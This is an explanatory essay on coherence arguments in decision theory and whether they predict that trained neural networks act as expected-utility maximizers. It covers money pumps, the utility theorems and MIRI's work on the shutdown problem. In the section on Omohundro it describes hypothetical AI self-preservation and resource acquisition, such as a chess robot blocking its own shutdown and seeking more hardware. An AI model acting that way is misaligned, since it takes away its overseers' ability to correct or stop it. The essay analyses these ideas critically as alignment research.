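# Coherence arguments and whether the difficulties of idealized agents carry over to trained neural networks

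## The premise and what depends on it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of its early theory concerned idealized agents, which are mathematical models of decision-makers that give every possible outcome a fixed score and always pick the option with the highest expected score. Researchers could not find a way to make such agents do certain things, the best known of which is accepting shutdown. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which learn from huge amounts of text and from practice on tasks, and engineers do not write a scoring of outcomes into them. Whether the same difficulties apply to these systems depends on the coherence premise, the claim that sufficiently capable trained systems will behave approximately like coherent expected-utility maximizers.

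### Preferences, utilities and coherence

A commuter chooses each morning between her bicycle and the bus. She prefers a dry ride to the bus, and the bus to a wet ride. A utility function assigns higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers, say 10 for the dry ride, 6 for the bus and 0 for the wet ride. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With a 30 percent chance of rain, cycling has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is higher than the bus's 6, so she cycles. With a 50 percent chance, cycling's expected utility falls to 5, and she takes the bus.

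The size of the numbers means nothing on its own, since doubling all three would leave every choice unchanged. The 6 represents where the bus falls between the other two outcomes, which means that at a 40 percent chance of rain she would not care whether she took the bus.

Her choices are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, a short list of consistency rules. If they do, some set of numbers describes her as maximizing expected utility, however she actually makes them. No set of numbers would fit if she cycled when the forecast gave a 50 percent chance of rain but took the bus at 30 percent, while still preferring dry rides to wet ones. Nor would any fit circular preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and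 who would pay a little for each swap until they had the original fruit again and less money. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

### The inference in three steps

The argument from idealized agents to real machines runs like this:

1. Certain problems resist solution for idealized agents.
2. Sufficiently capable trained networks will behave like idealized agents.
3. So those problems will arise for sufficiently capable trained networks too.

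Anyone can check the first step on paper by reading the proposals and finding where they fail. The second step is a prediction about machines, many of which do not exist yet, and work on the first step does not make the prediction more likely to be true.

This matters most to people who take their view of alignment from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that did much of the early work on idealized agents. MIRI ran workshops on the shutdown problem, the task of describing an agent that neither causes nor prevents the pressing of its own off switch. The mathematicians who attended included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, but nobody found a good answer. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares describe the workshops in the online supplement to their 2025 book, and they treat trouble in toy models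 as a sign of trouble in real systems. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints parts of that supplement. Readers who conclude that alignment must be hard because able people tried for years and failed are relying on step two, perhaps without noticing. If trained networks turn out to be a different sort of thing from idealized agents, the workshops established little beyond a finding about a mathematical model.

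A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* drew roughly that conclusion, writing that the problems "basically don't matter for the behavior of our LLM agents". This may be true of current systems. But the premise is about sufficiently capable systems, and its defenders can reply that current ones are not yet capable enough.

Step one also has critics. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that society has spent very little total effort on alignment, and that MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility (an AI's readiness to let people correct it) "is not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, conceding that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that none of the difficulties he discusses would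 be beyond human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he argues that we will have neither.

Alignment could still be hard if step two is false, because a network could be dangerous in ways that the theory of idealized agents does not cover.

### What MIRI said had failed

MIRI has written candidly about different research projects that did not work out, and its statements are easy to mistake for a single admission.

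The research agenda closest to the subject of idealized agents is the one MIRI published in 2014 and later renamed "Agent Foundations". *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, including one on corrigibility and one on idealized decision theory. Others cover topics such as logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims one has not had time to prove) and Vingean reflection (how a system can reason reliably about a successor more capable than itself). Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* sorts the problems into highly reliable agent designs, error-tolerant agent designs and value specification.

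In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", which Nate Soares (2018) described in *2018 Update*. These foundations were meant to be transparent from the start and to provide an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains today's networks. The work consisted largely of building software to test ideas, and MIRI kept the technical details private. It also continued its research on the 2014 problems.

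MIRI gave up on the 2017 project. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He could not tell whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory, and he kept some hope in the theory. His remark is about an attempt to replace gradient descent, so it is weak evidence for step one, even though he had described the project as continuous with the older work.

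The Agent Foundations team left MIRI in mid-2024 because, as MIRI (2024) announced, Soares and Yudkowsky had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI also praised the team's work in the announcement. Some months earlier, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, had written in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what the problem requires, and that policy and communications would probably now take priority over research. MIRI repeated this in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) and added that it had grown relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier development.

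None of these statements includes a rejection of the idealized agent as a model or a claim to have proved that the problems are unsolvable. The narrower failure, at the workshops on shutdown, is the one directly relevant to the three-step inference.

MIRI had a second reason for studying idealized agents, which depends less on step two. Soares wrote in *2018 Update* that solutions to the 2014 problems would not directly tell anyone how to build a safe system. The purpose was what he called deconfusion, or becoming able to think about words like "optimization" and "aiming" without talking nonsense. One could defend the early work by comparing it to a physicist's study of a frictionless ball, which does not predict that real balls have no friction. That defense supports the research, but applying a particular difficulty to a particular machine still requires an argument that the machine resembles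 the idealized agent in the relevant ways.

### How a network gets its behavior

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them or more. To train such a model, developers give it a stretch of text and have it assign a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. They then compute the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the word or fragment that did come next. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in that direction. This method is called gradient descent, and developers repeat the step over an enormous quantity of text.

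The resulting model continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and developers score each attempt with a number called the reward and adjust the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

No one in this process writes down a list of outcomes with a utility for each. By contrast, the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, built in a function that scored positions and a search that looked for the move leading to the best score. One could point to the part of the machine that held its "preferences". A language model's loss and reward are also scores, but the training program uses them to determine how the weights change, and the finished model runs without them.

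Soares and Christiano disagree about a great deal, but both say one should not count on a model adopting the training score as its own aim. Soares compares training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures who like ice cream and use birth control. Christiano writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that training an AI to maximize a reward does not generically produce an AI motivated to maximize reward.

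This agreement doesn't settle step two. A network might end up with coherent preferences that nobody chose, which is the outcome Soares fears, or with a collection of habits that no utility function usefully summarizes. Since developers don't program coherence in directly, people who expect it need a selection argument, meaning an argument that training or competition favors coherent systems.

### Five properties that go by one name

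In step two, "coherent" means that a system's choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. In the wider debate, people use the word for at least four other properties, and a system can have one of these properties without having the others.

A program that always picks the option labeled "A" obeys the axioms, because it maximizes expected utility under a utility function that values picking A above anything else. But it is not goal-directed, if that means reliably steering toward certain outcomes and adapting when obstacles appear. If the label is moved to a different option, the program picks that option, whatever the consequences.

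An agent can also be goal-directed and violate the axioms. Suppose a delivery robot gets every parcel to the right room, going round locked doors and broken lifts on the way, but would use a little extra battery charge to take the red corridor rather than the blue, the blue rather than the green, and the green rather than the red. Its corridor preferences form a cycle, which the axioms rule out.

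A third property is giving the same answer on repeated runs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from this variation rather than from a consistent mistake. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has an error-incoherence of zero on that question, but it may still fail to stay on task in any job that takes more than a few minutes.

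The fourth is staying on one task for a long time. Researchers often measure this by an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent could stay on task without giving the same answer each time. For example, it might rebuild a company's billing software from start to finish but produce three quite different designs when run three times.

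The last of these is having the same values in every context. A language model can take on many personas, which are characters or roles with their own patterns of stated values and behavior. It might turn down every risky bet when playing a careful accountant and accept every one when playing a gambler in a story, with perfectly consistent choices within each role. Such a model has local coherence, meaning consistency within one context or persona, but lacks global coherence, meaning consistency across all its contexts and personas. A chatbot could also have constant values but lack something else. For example, it might put honesty above politeness in every role but lose track of a project's purpose after an hour.

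A system can have one of these properties without another, so evidence about one is at best indirect evidence about another. Longer time horizons do not by themselves show that a model's preferences obey the axioms, and a model that gives different answers on Monday and Tuesday may be goal-directed on both days. The program that always picks A also raises a difficulty for the premise, because it satisfies the axioms but would not resist shutdown. The problems of idealized agents therefore carry over only if a trained system has coherent preferences about outcomes in the world and is goal-directed enough to act on them.

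### Who holds what

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise. They expect any system able to achieve hard things in the world to look coherent in its choices, because incoherent choices waste what the system is trying to get. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that any behavior fits some utility function, so coherence alone does not imply the pursuit of goals. Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, doubts that the theorems' notion of coherence has a clear meaning when applied to real-world behavior. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem shows agents must be coherent to avoid exploitation, and points to agents with incomplete preferences. For some pairs of options, these agents neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent between them. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, suspects that systems become less coherent, in the sense of pursuing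 one consistent objective, as they grow more capable, and that their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

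## Money pumps and the utility theorems, 1926 to 1955

The mathematics of coherence comes from philosophers, economists and statisticians who were writing mostly about people. Part of it consists of representation theorems, which prove that if an agent's choices obey certain axioms, then some utility function describes those choices. The rest consists of arguments that an agent who breaks the axioms can lose money and get nothing in return.

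### Ramsey's bets

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability", an essay in which he proposed measuring the strength of a person's beliefs by the bets they would accept. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60 percent chance that it will stay dry. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is then worth 60 cents to him, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells him both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so he is certain to lose 20 cents.

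Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. Ramsey remarked that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability is vulnerable to one, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved it in the 1930s.

Ramsey knew that money is a poor measure of utility, since a dollar matters less to a rich man than to a poor one, so he also showed how to measure utilities. Suppose a person thinks a coin is fair and is indifferent between two gambles on it. One gives A on heads and D on tails, and the other gives B on heads and C on tails. Then the difference in utility between A and B must equal the difference between C and D. Enough comparisons of this kind produce a complete utility scale.

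Ramsey first offered this as psychology, a rough account of how people actually act. He changed his mind in a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, published after his death. It treats the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility. People have also read the later theorems both as descriptions of behavior and as standards for it.

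### The four axioms

John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, needed numerical payoffs for their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They stated that such numbers exist for any agent whose preferences meet a few conditions, and added the proof to the second edition in 1947. Their agent chooses among lotteries, which give outcomes with known probabilities.

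Write A ≽ B if the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B if it prefers A, and A ∼ B if it is indifferent. Write pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Textbooks now usually give these four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison leaves the preference as it was. If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above 0 and up to 1.
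- Continuity: nothing is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it fails to be outweighed. If A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence as a separate axiom. Around 1950, economists found that the two men had implicitly assumed it in their treatment of indifference.

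### What the theorem proves

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that A ≽ B exactly when

Σ P(o | A) × u(o) ≥ Σ P(o | B) × u(o),

where P(o | A) is the probability that lottery A gives outcome o, and each sum runs over all the outcomes. In other words, the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. The function is unique up to scale and zero point: if u fits, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Temperature scales have the same freedom, which is why one can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

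The idea of the proof is simple when there is a best outcome and a worst one. The best gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, the axioms guarantee a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst. The outcome's utility is p. The commuter's bus, at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, gets 0.6 on this scale.

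We can now replace each prize in a complicated lottery with the best-or-worst lottery that the agent likes equally well. Independence, together with the other axioms, ensures that the agent likes the new lottery exactly as much as the original. The new lottery can only end in the best or the worst outcome, and its overall chance of the best is the original lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

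### Savage's version, without given probabilities

Dice and roulette wheels have known probabilities, but most decisions depend on events whose probabilities are not given. The statistician Leonard Savage addressed these decisions in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, an agent chooses among acts, and each act assigns a consequence to every way the world might turn out. From seven postulates about preferences among acts, Savage derived a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence, such that the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are again unique up to scale and zero point. Roughly, an agent considers rain more likely than snow if it would rather receive a prize when it rains than the same prize when it snows.

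Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequence whenever a certain event fails to occur, the preference between them should not depend on what that consequence is. The economist Daniel Ellsberg later found choices that break this principle. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes them in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both preferences. Anyone who thinks red is more likely than black should also think "red or yellow" is more likely than "black or yellow", because yellow adds the same probability to both.

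Such people are not confused about the rules. They dislike betting on unknown odds, and the question is whether that dislike costs them anything.

### Mr. S. and the department head

The money pump comes from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In their example, a department head offers Mr. S. three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate because the prestige outweighs the small difference in salary, and he prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank.

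The department head lets Mr. S. trade up from assistant to associate professor for $25, and then from associate to full professor for another $25. As Mr. S. is leaving, the head remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, and offers to arrange that too.

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, each by enough to pay $1 for the swap. If it starts with A, it pays for B, then for C, then for A again, and ends up with what it started with, minus $3. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better. The agent's strategy is dominated because it could have kept A.

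Davidson and colleagues also had an objection to such preferences that doesn't involve trading. They held that a rational choice selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other, but whichever job Mr. S. takes, there is another he likes better. They also saw a difficulty in applying either argument to real people. Mr. S. makes his choices one after another, so he may have changed his mind between them, and each choice could then fit a consistent ranking. They therefore favored treating preferences as lasting dispositions, for which particular choices are only evidence.

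### A pump for the Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published pairs of gambles on which many sensible people break independence. Savage admitted that he had at first made the choices Allais predicted, though he later decided that they were a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the following version in blog posts of 2008. Would you rather have

- $24,000 for certain, or
- a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and otherwise nothing?

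Many people take the certain $24,000. Now multiply both chances of winning by 0.34. Would you rather have

- a 34 percent chance of $24,000, or
- a 33 percent chance of $27,000?

Many of the same people now take the $27,000 gamble, since the chances look about equal and the prize is larger. If the utility of nothing is 0, choosing the certain $24,000 means that u($24,000) is greater than 33/34 × u($27,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives 0.34 × u($24,000) > 0.33 × u($27,000), which contradicts the choice in the scaled-down pair. So no utility function fits both choices, however risk-averse the person is.

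We can turn this into a money pump by splitting the scaled-down gamble into two draws. The agent has a 34 percent chance of passing the first draw and otherwise gets nothing. If it passes, it gets what its ticket promises, either $24,000 outright or a second draw with a 33/34 chance of $27,000.

1. The agent starts with the $24,000 ticket. Before the first draw this amounts to a 34 percent chance of $24,000, and the agent prefers a 33 percent chance of $27,000. It pays a cent to switch.
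2. The first draw takes place. With a 66 percent chance the game ends, and the agent has lost its cent.
3. If the agent survives, it holds a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and it prefers $24,000 for certain. It pays another cent to switch back.

If the agent survives, it collects the $24,000 its original ticket would have paid, minus two cents. If not, it loses one cent. Keeping that ticket would have been better in either case.

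### Agents that look ahead

Both pumps work only on an agent that treats each offer as if it were the last. Gustafsson concedes that this makes them unconvincing. An agent can be outwitted by someone who knows more without being irrational, so a fair test must let the agent know the whole series of offers in advance.

An agent that knows the series of trades in advance can reason backward from the end. If it held C, it would pay to swap it for A. Accepting C while it holds B would therefore leave it with A and $3 less than it started with, so it prefers to keep B. Knowing that it will stop there, it can safely buy B for $1, as it wants to, and the pump stops after one swap. In the Allais case, the agent foresees that it would switch back after surviving, so it never pays the first cent.

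But the exploiter can change the order of the offers. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes a pump that backward reasoning does not stop, because the exploiter keeps making offers after a refusal. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz pointed out a weakness in this pump in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). The backward reasoning requires the agent to trust its future rationality even at points it could reach only by first choosing irrationally.

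Gustafsson's "upfront" pump avoids this by taking the payment at the start. The agent still prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and it begins with A. It knows that it will face up to three offers:

1. Pay $1, keep A and hear no more offers.
2. If it refuses, exchange A for C and stop.
3. If it refuses that too, exchange A for B and stop.

At the third offer the agent would take B, since it prefers B to A. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between C and B, and it would take C. That makes the first offer effectively a choice between C and A with $1 less. The agent prefers A to C by more than a dollar, so it pays, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Paying ends the game, so the argument doesn't depend on how the agent would behave after a mistake. If small differences in money don't change the agent's preferences, a longer version extracts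 more than $1,000,000.

The same trick works on the Allais choices. This time the agent starts with the $27,000 ticket, and the exploiter announces that if the agent survives the first draw, he will offer to exchange the ticket for $24,000 in cash. The agent knows it would accept. But before the draw it prefers a 33 percent chance of $27,000 to a 34 percent chance of $24,000, so it pays the exploiter a cent to withdraw an offer that it was free to decline.

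Paying may be sensible for an agent that cannot trust its later self, much as a dieter might pay someone to take the biscuits away. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational given the preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves because they prevent the agent from keeping what it already has.

### Refusing to play

An agent with circular preferences might also refuse to pay for any swap. Gustafsson replies that preferring one thing to another means preferring it by some margin, so the agent must be willing to give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get it.

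The agent could object instead that the exploiter has misdescribed its options, since it may want the whole tour from A to B to C and back. A commenter on *A confusion about preference orderings*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that an agent content to go round forever, even if it pays to do so, may have acyclic preferences over entire histories. Gustafsson replies that if outcomes can be redescribed without limit, no behavior counts as irrational. He would therefore distinguish two outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference. That rule preserves the money-pump argument, but it relies on a judgment about what is worth caring about, which the axioms do not supply.

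Resolute choice is the most discussed way to escape the money pump. A resolute agent makes a plan, such as turning down every offer, and sticks to it even when it would otherwise choose differently, so it keeps A. Gustafsson distinguishes six ways of being resolute and rejects them all. If the agent follows its plan while preferring, all things considered, to abandon it, he thinks it acts irrationally. If making the plan changes its preferences, then the original preferences were defective, and the money-pump argument has succeeded. If making the plan removes its ability to deviate, the agent has an option that the original problem did not include. If it values keeping to plans for their own sake, it is honoring a sunk cost, because the reasons for the plan have gone by the time of the last offer.

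These replies assume what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on how it got there. A LessWrong post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, questions whether so restrictive an assumption can support a general rule of rationality. This doubt is reasonable. Separability is plausible as a view about reasons, but Gustafsson's case against resoluteness is less useful for predicting whether an agent will lose money. A machine built to carry out its plans would keep both A and its dollar, even if philosophers judged its choices irrational.

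Critics have also objected that money pumps prove too much. In one example, a person receives an endless series of offers, each of which adds to her winnings, but if she accepts them all she must return everything and pay a penalty. Someone who merely prefers more money to less seems bound to accept every offer and end up poorer. Gustafsson answers that rationality cannot require a person who looks ahead to accept every offer. If she expected to accept all the later ones, she would see that accepting the first led to a loss, and she would refuse it.

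### From breaking an axiom to losing something

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent obeys the axioms, some utility function fits its preferences. The converse also holds, so an agent that breaks an axiom has no such function. Neither result shows that the agent will lose money, so one can accept both without thinking there is anything wrong with Mr. S. Showing that his preferences cost him money requires a separate argument with its own premises.

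Money pumps against some violations need only modest premises. The pump against the Allais choices assumes that the agent reasons backward, that paying for what one could keep for free is irrational, and that strict preferences have some margin, along with a few background principles such as separability. This pump rules out reversals like the Allais one, but the full independence axiom also forbids an agent that prefers A to B from becoming indifferent once the same third lottery is mixed into both. To cover that case, Gustafsson has to assume completeness and transitivity. His argument for transitivity also assumes completeness, and his pump for completeness needs further premises.

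Continuity cannot be defended by a money-pump argument in the strict sense. Someone who will not accept any risk of sudden death for a second candy bar violates it. An exploiter can charge such a person a fixed fee for removing a risk of death, however small the risk. Gustafsson calls this almost a money-pump argument, because the person gets at least a tiny gain in safety for the fee.

In one economic setting, the cost of inconsistency can be calculated exactly. Suppose a shopper buys one bag of rice and two of beans when rice costs $1 and beans cost $2, then buys two of rice and one of beans when the prices are reversed. Each basket costs her $5. Had she bought them in the opposite order, each would have cost $4, so a dealer who did the buying for her could keep $2. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, prove that the most a dealer can extract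 this way equals the least utility the shopper could be wasting, assuming the value she places on goods can be added to money. She loses the $2 even if there is no dealer. But the result measures waste against a particular class of utility functions, so it does not extend to every violation of the four axioms.

Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires. He does not try to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to do harm, and he considers the likelihood of meeting an exploiter irrelevant. Predicting that an actual agent will become coherent requires knowing how often incoherent preferences cause losses and whether anything corrects those preferences.

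## From theorems to predictions about machines, 2007 to 2017

In 2007 Steve Omohundro, who ran a company working on self-improving software, proposed that an advanced AI would find and correct its own incoherent preferences. Over the next ten years Yudkowsky extended the idea to AI systems that people or outside processes optimize, and he and MIRI used it to justify describing advanced AI with utility functions.

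### A machine that repairs itself

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that self-improving systems will converge on the expected-utility maximizer of von Neumann's economics. He explained his reasoning in a talk that September, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He said it is hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history must obey a particular list of axioms, and that a stronger argument is that it will lose something by breaking them.

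He therefore restated the theorems in terms of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit according to the system's own preferences. The resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and every computation or physical action uses them. Someone with circular preferences about which of three cities to be in can waste fuel driving between them, even if nobody is exploiting those preferences.

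Animals have vulnerabilities too. Omohundro remembered a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, the ones that ignored them would have left more offspring, but evolution corrects only mistakes that come up. Competitors in a market likewise exploit only the weaknesses they have found. A self-improving AI could examine its own design and remove weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. Omohundro therefore expected economic theory to describe AIs much better than it describes people, whether their builders started from neural networks or from theorem provers.

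Omohundro then named four "drives" that such a system would have: efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources, and creativity. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example was a chess-playing robot. The robot would win no more games if someone turned it off, so it gives that outcome a very low utility and acts to prevent it, although its programmer never thought about self-preservation. It also tries to acquire more hardware, because that would help it win more games.

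### What Omohundro assumed

Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. This definition assumes much of his conclusion. A system that pursues a goal could repair itself to remove its remaining inconsistencies, but nothing in the argument implies that a system with only habits would acquire a goal.

The argument also works only if the system recognizes its losses. A traveler with circular preferences likes each leg of the trip, so she can count the whole loop as a waste only if she has a steady preference for keeping her time or fuel. Yudkowsky later made this assumption explicit in his own version, where the agent has a coherent preference for money and an incoherent preference for location. The coherent preference gives the agent a reason to repair the incoherent one, which it would otherwise lack.

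A further difficulty is that removing irrationalities takes resources. In a ten-minute talk in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that an AI would have an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The limit of this process is a rational economic agent. He then dropped the condition about resources and proceeded "on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational". How close a real system would get to the limit depends on the resources each repair uses and saves, and he estimated neither.

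He also described the expected utility theorem as showing that any agent must maximize expected utility or be open to exploitation. This description takes the premises of the money-pump arguments for granted.

Finally, the AI has to want to change itself. Omohundro thought it would, since an improvement made today would benefit it for the rest of its future. But he expected it to be careful, because a modification that subtly altered its goals would be a disaster by its present standards. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib disputes the assumption that an AI would want to change itself, though he too discusses AIs that are agents maximizing objective functions.

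### The Arbital argument

Yudkowsky's version does not require a machine that rewrites itself. He wrote it for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, under the title *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Incoherent preferences lead to dominated strategies, such as spending $150 on three taxi rides that end where they began.
2. Any AI powerful enough to matter will have gone through strong and general optimization.
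3. Optimization of this kind removes dominated behavior wherever a better alternative is easy to see and cheap to compute.
4. If humans can predict a mistake in advance, it is cheap enough to compute that an advanced agent can find and remove it too.
5. Humans will therefore be unable to name in advance any serious violation of coherence that the agent will commit, and should reason about it as if it were coherent.

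Step 1 relies on money pumps. For step 2, Yudkowsky gave two reasons in Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, either of which would be enough. The practical ways of building a powerful AI tend to involve a great deal of optimization, and an AI that is already powerful would probably optimize itself. He put the probability of step 2 at 75 percent. The exception he described was an AI that people make by applying a lot of computing power to known algorithms, and then somehow stop from modifying itself or creating other agents.

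Step 3 treats several kinds of optimization as if they had the same effect. Yudkowsky wrote that the agent itself might notice the wasted taxi fares, that its programmers might object to them, or that reinforcement learning might favor behavior without them. But programmers remove what they consider wasteful, while reinforcement learning removes what lowers the reward. If the agent's own preferences differ from the reward, training could leave it with a circular preference that never lowers the reward. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this, writing that there would be a loophole if some kind of optimization produced a capable agent but was sure to overlook a particular incoherence, and if the agent also tolerated that incoherence in itself.

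### The human observer

Yudkowsky did not claim that advanced agents will be perfectly coherent, since perfect coherence takes too much computing. Suppose someone asks an AI for the probability of a mathematical claim A, and later for the probability that A and B are both true, where B is a useful step in proving A. Seeing B may help the AI find a proof of A, so it may give a higher number the second time. The answers then break the laws of probability, because A and B together can never be more probable than A alone, even though the AI has learned nothing new about the outside world.

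He therefore weakened the claim to one about what humans can foresee. An advanced AI might still go in circles when avoiding them is too hard to compute. But he wrote in 2017 that humans, with "our tiny human brains", won't spot those circles either.

This is reasonable to say about anyone watching a much stronger player. A beginner who thinks she has spotted a grandmaster's blunder is nearly always wrong, because he would have seen it too. But she can't predict his next move just because she finds no mistakes in his play. Similarly, to forecast that an AI will resist shutdown, one has to know what it is trying to achieve, and one can't learn that from the absence of visible mistakes. Shah's objection applies here, since the program that always picks option A makes no visible mistakes either.

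Yudkowsky called treating the agent as coherent a "final implicit step" in the argument. He knew of no relevant case where this step would fail, but he said that a failure there would open a hole in the whole argument. He said the argument could also fail if some incoherence did the agent no harm, and so was not worth removing, or if there were an undiscovered way of making decisions that was better than expected utility. He concluded that the coherence of advanced AI should not be a "load bearing premise" of a plan for building it safely, unless the plan has other safeguards.

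His warning applies to people who would rely on coherence to keep an AI safe. Using coherence to look for dangers is less risky, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger.

### From fruit to machines

Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is a longer introduction to step 1. He wanted to answer a reader who asks why an AI would care about a formalism just because academics like it. Suppose Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades all eight apples for two oranges, then trades one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with five apples and an orange, three apples fewer than she started with. As long as apples are worth something to her, she would have done better not to trade, however she values them against oranges.

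He gives a similar example about a hospital administrator named Robert, who has $100 million to spend. For $10,000, Robert can train nurses in hygiene and save an expected 100 lives. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three, and a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one. If Robert saves as many lives as his budget allows, his choices will fit some consistent price for a life even if he has none in mind, apart from complications with projects too big for the remaining budget. If his choices fit no such price, he could have saved more people by moving the money around.

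The reasoning is sound, but Yudkowsky openly assumes that Robert cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Because he derives consistent trade-offs from that goal, the example cannot show that a machine will have a goal of this kind, or that it will pursue one thoroughly enough for its trade-offs to become consistent.

In a footnote, he describes his demonstrations as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", and for a real theorem he points to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. As he summarizes it, any rule for acting on observations either amounts to Bayesian updating (revising probabilities as evidence comes in) from some starting point, or is dominated by a rule that does. He concludes that, by default and barring special cases, expected utility is the obvious candidate for describing how an advanced AI would look to us.

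The researcher John Wentworth nominated the essay for LessWrong's annual review as the standard reference on its subject, but said it had major problems or missing pieces. He also complained that most critics knew only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and were attacking the wrong target.

### Why MIRI studied agents with unlimited computing power

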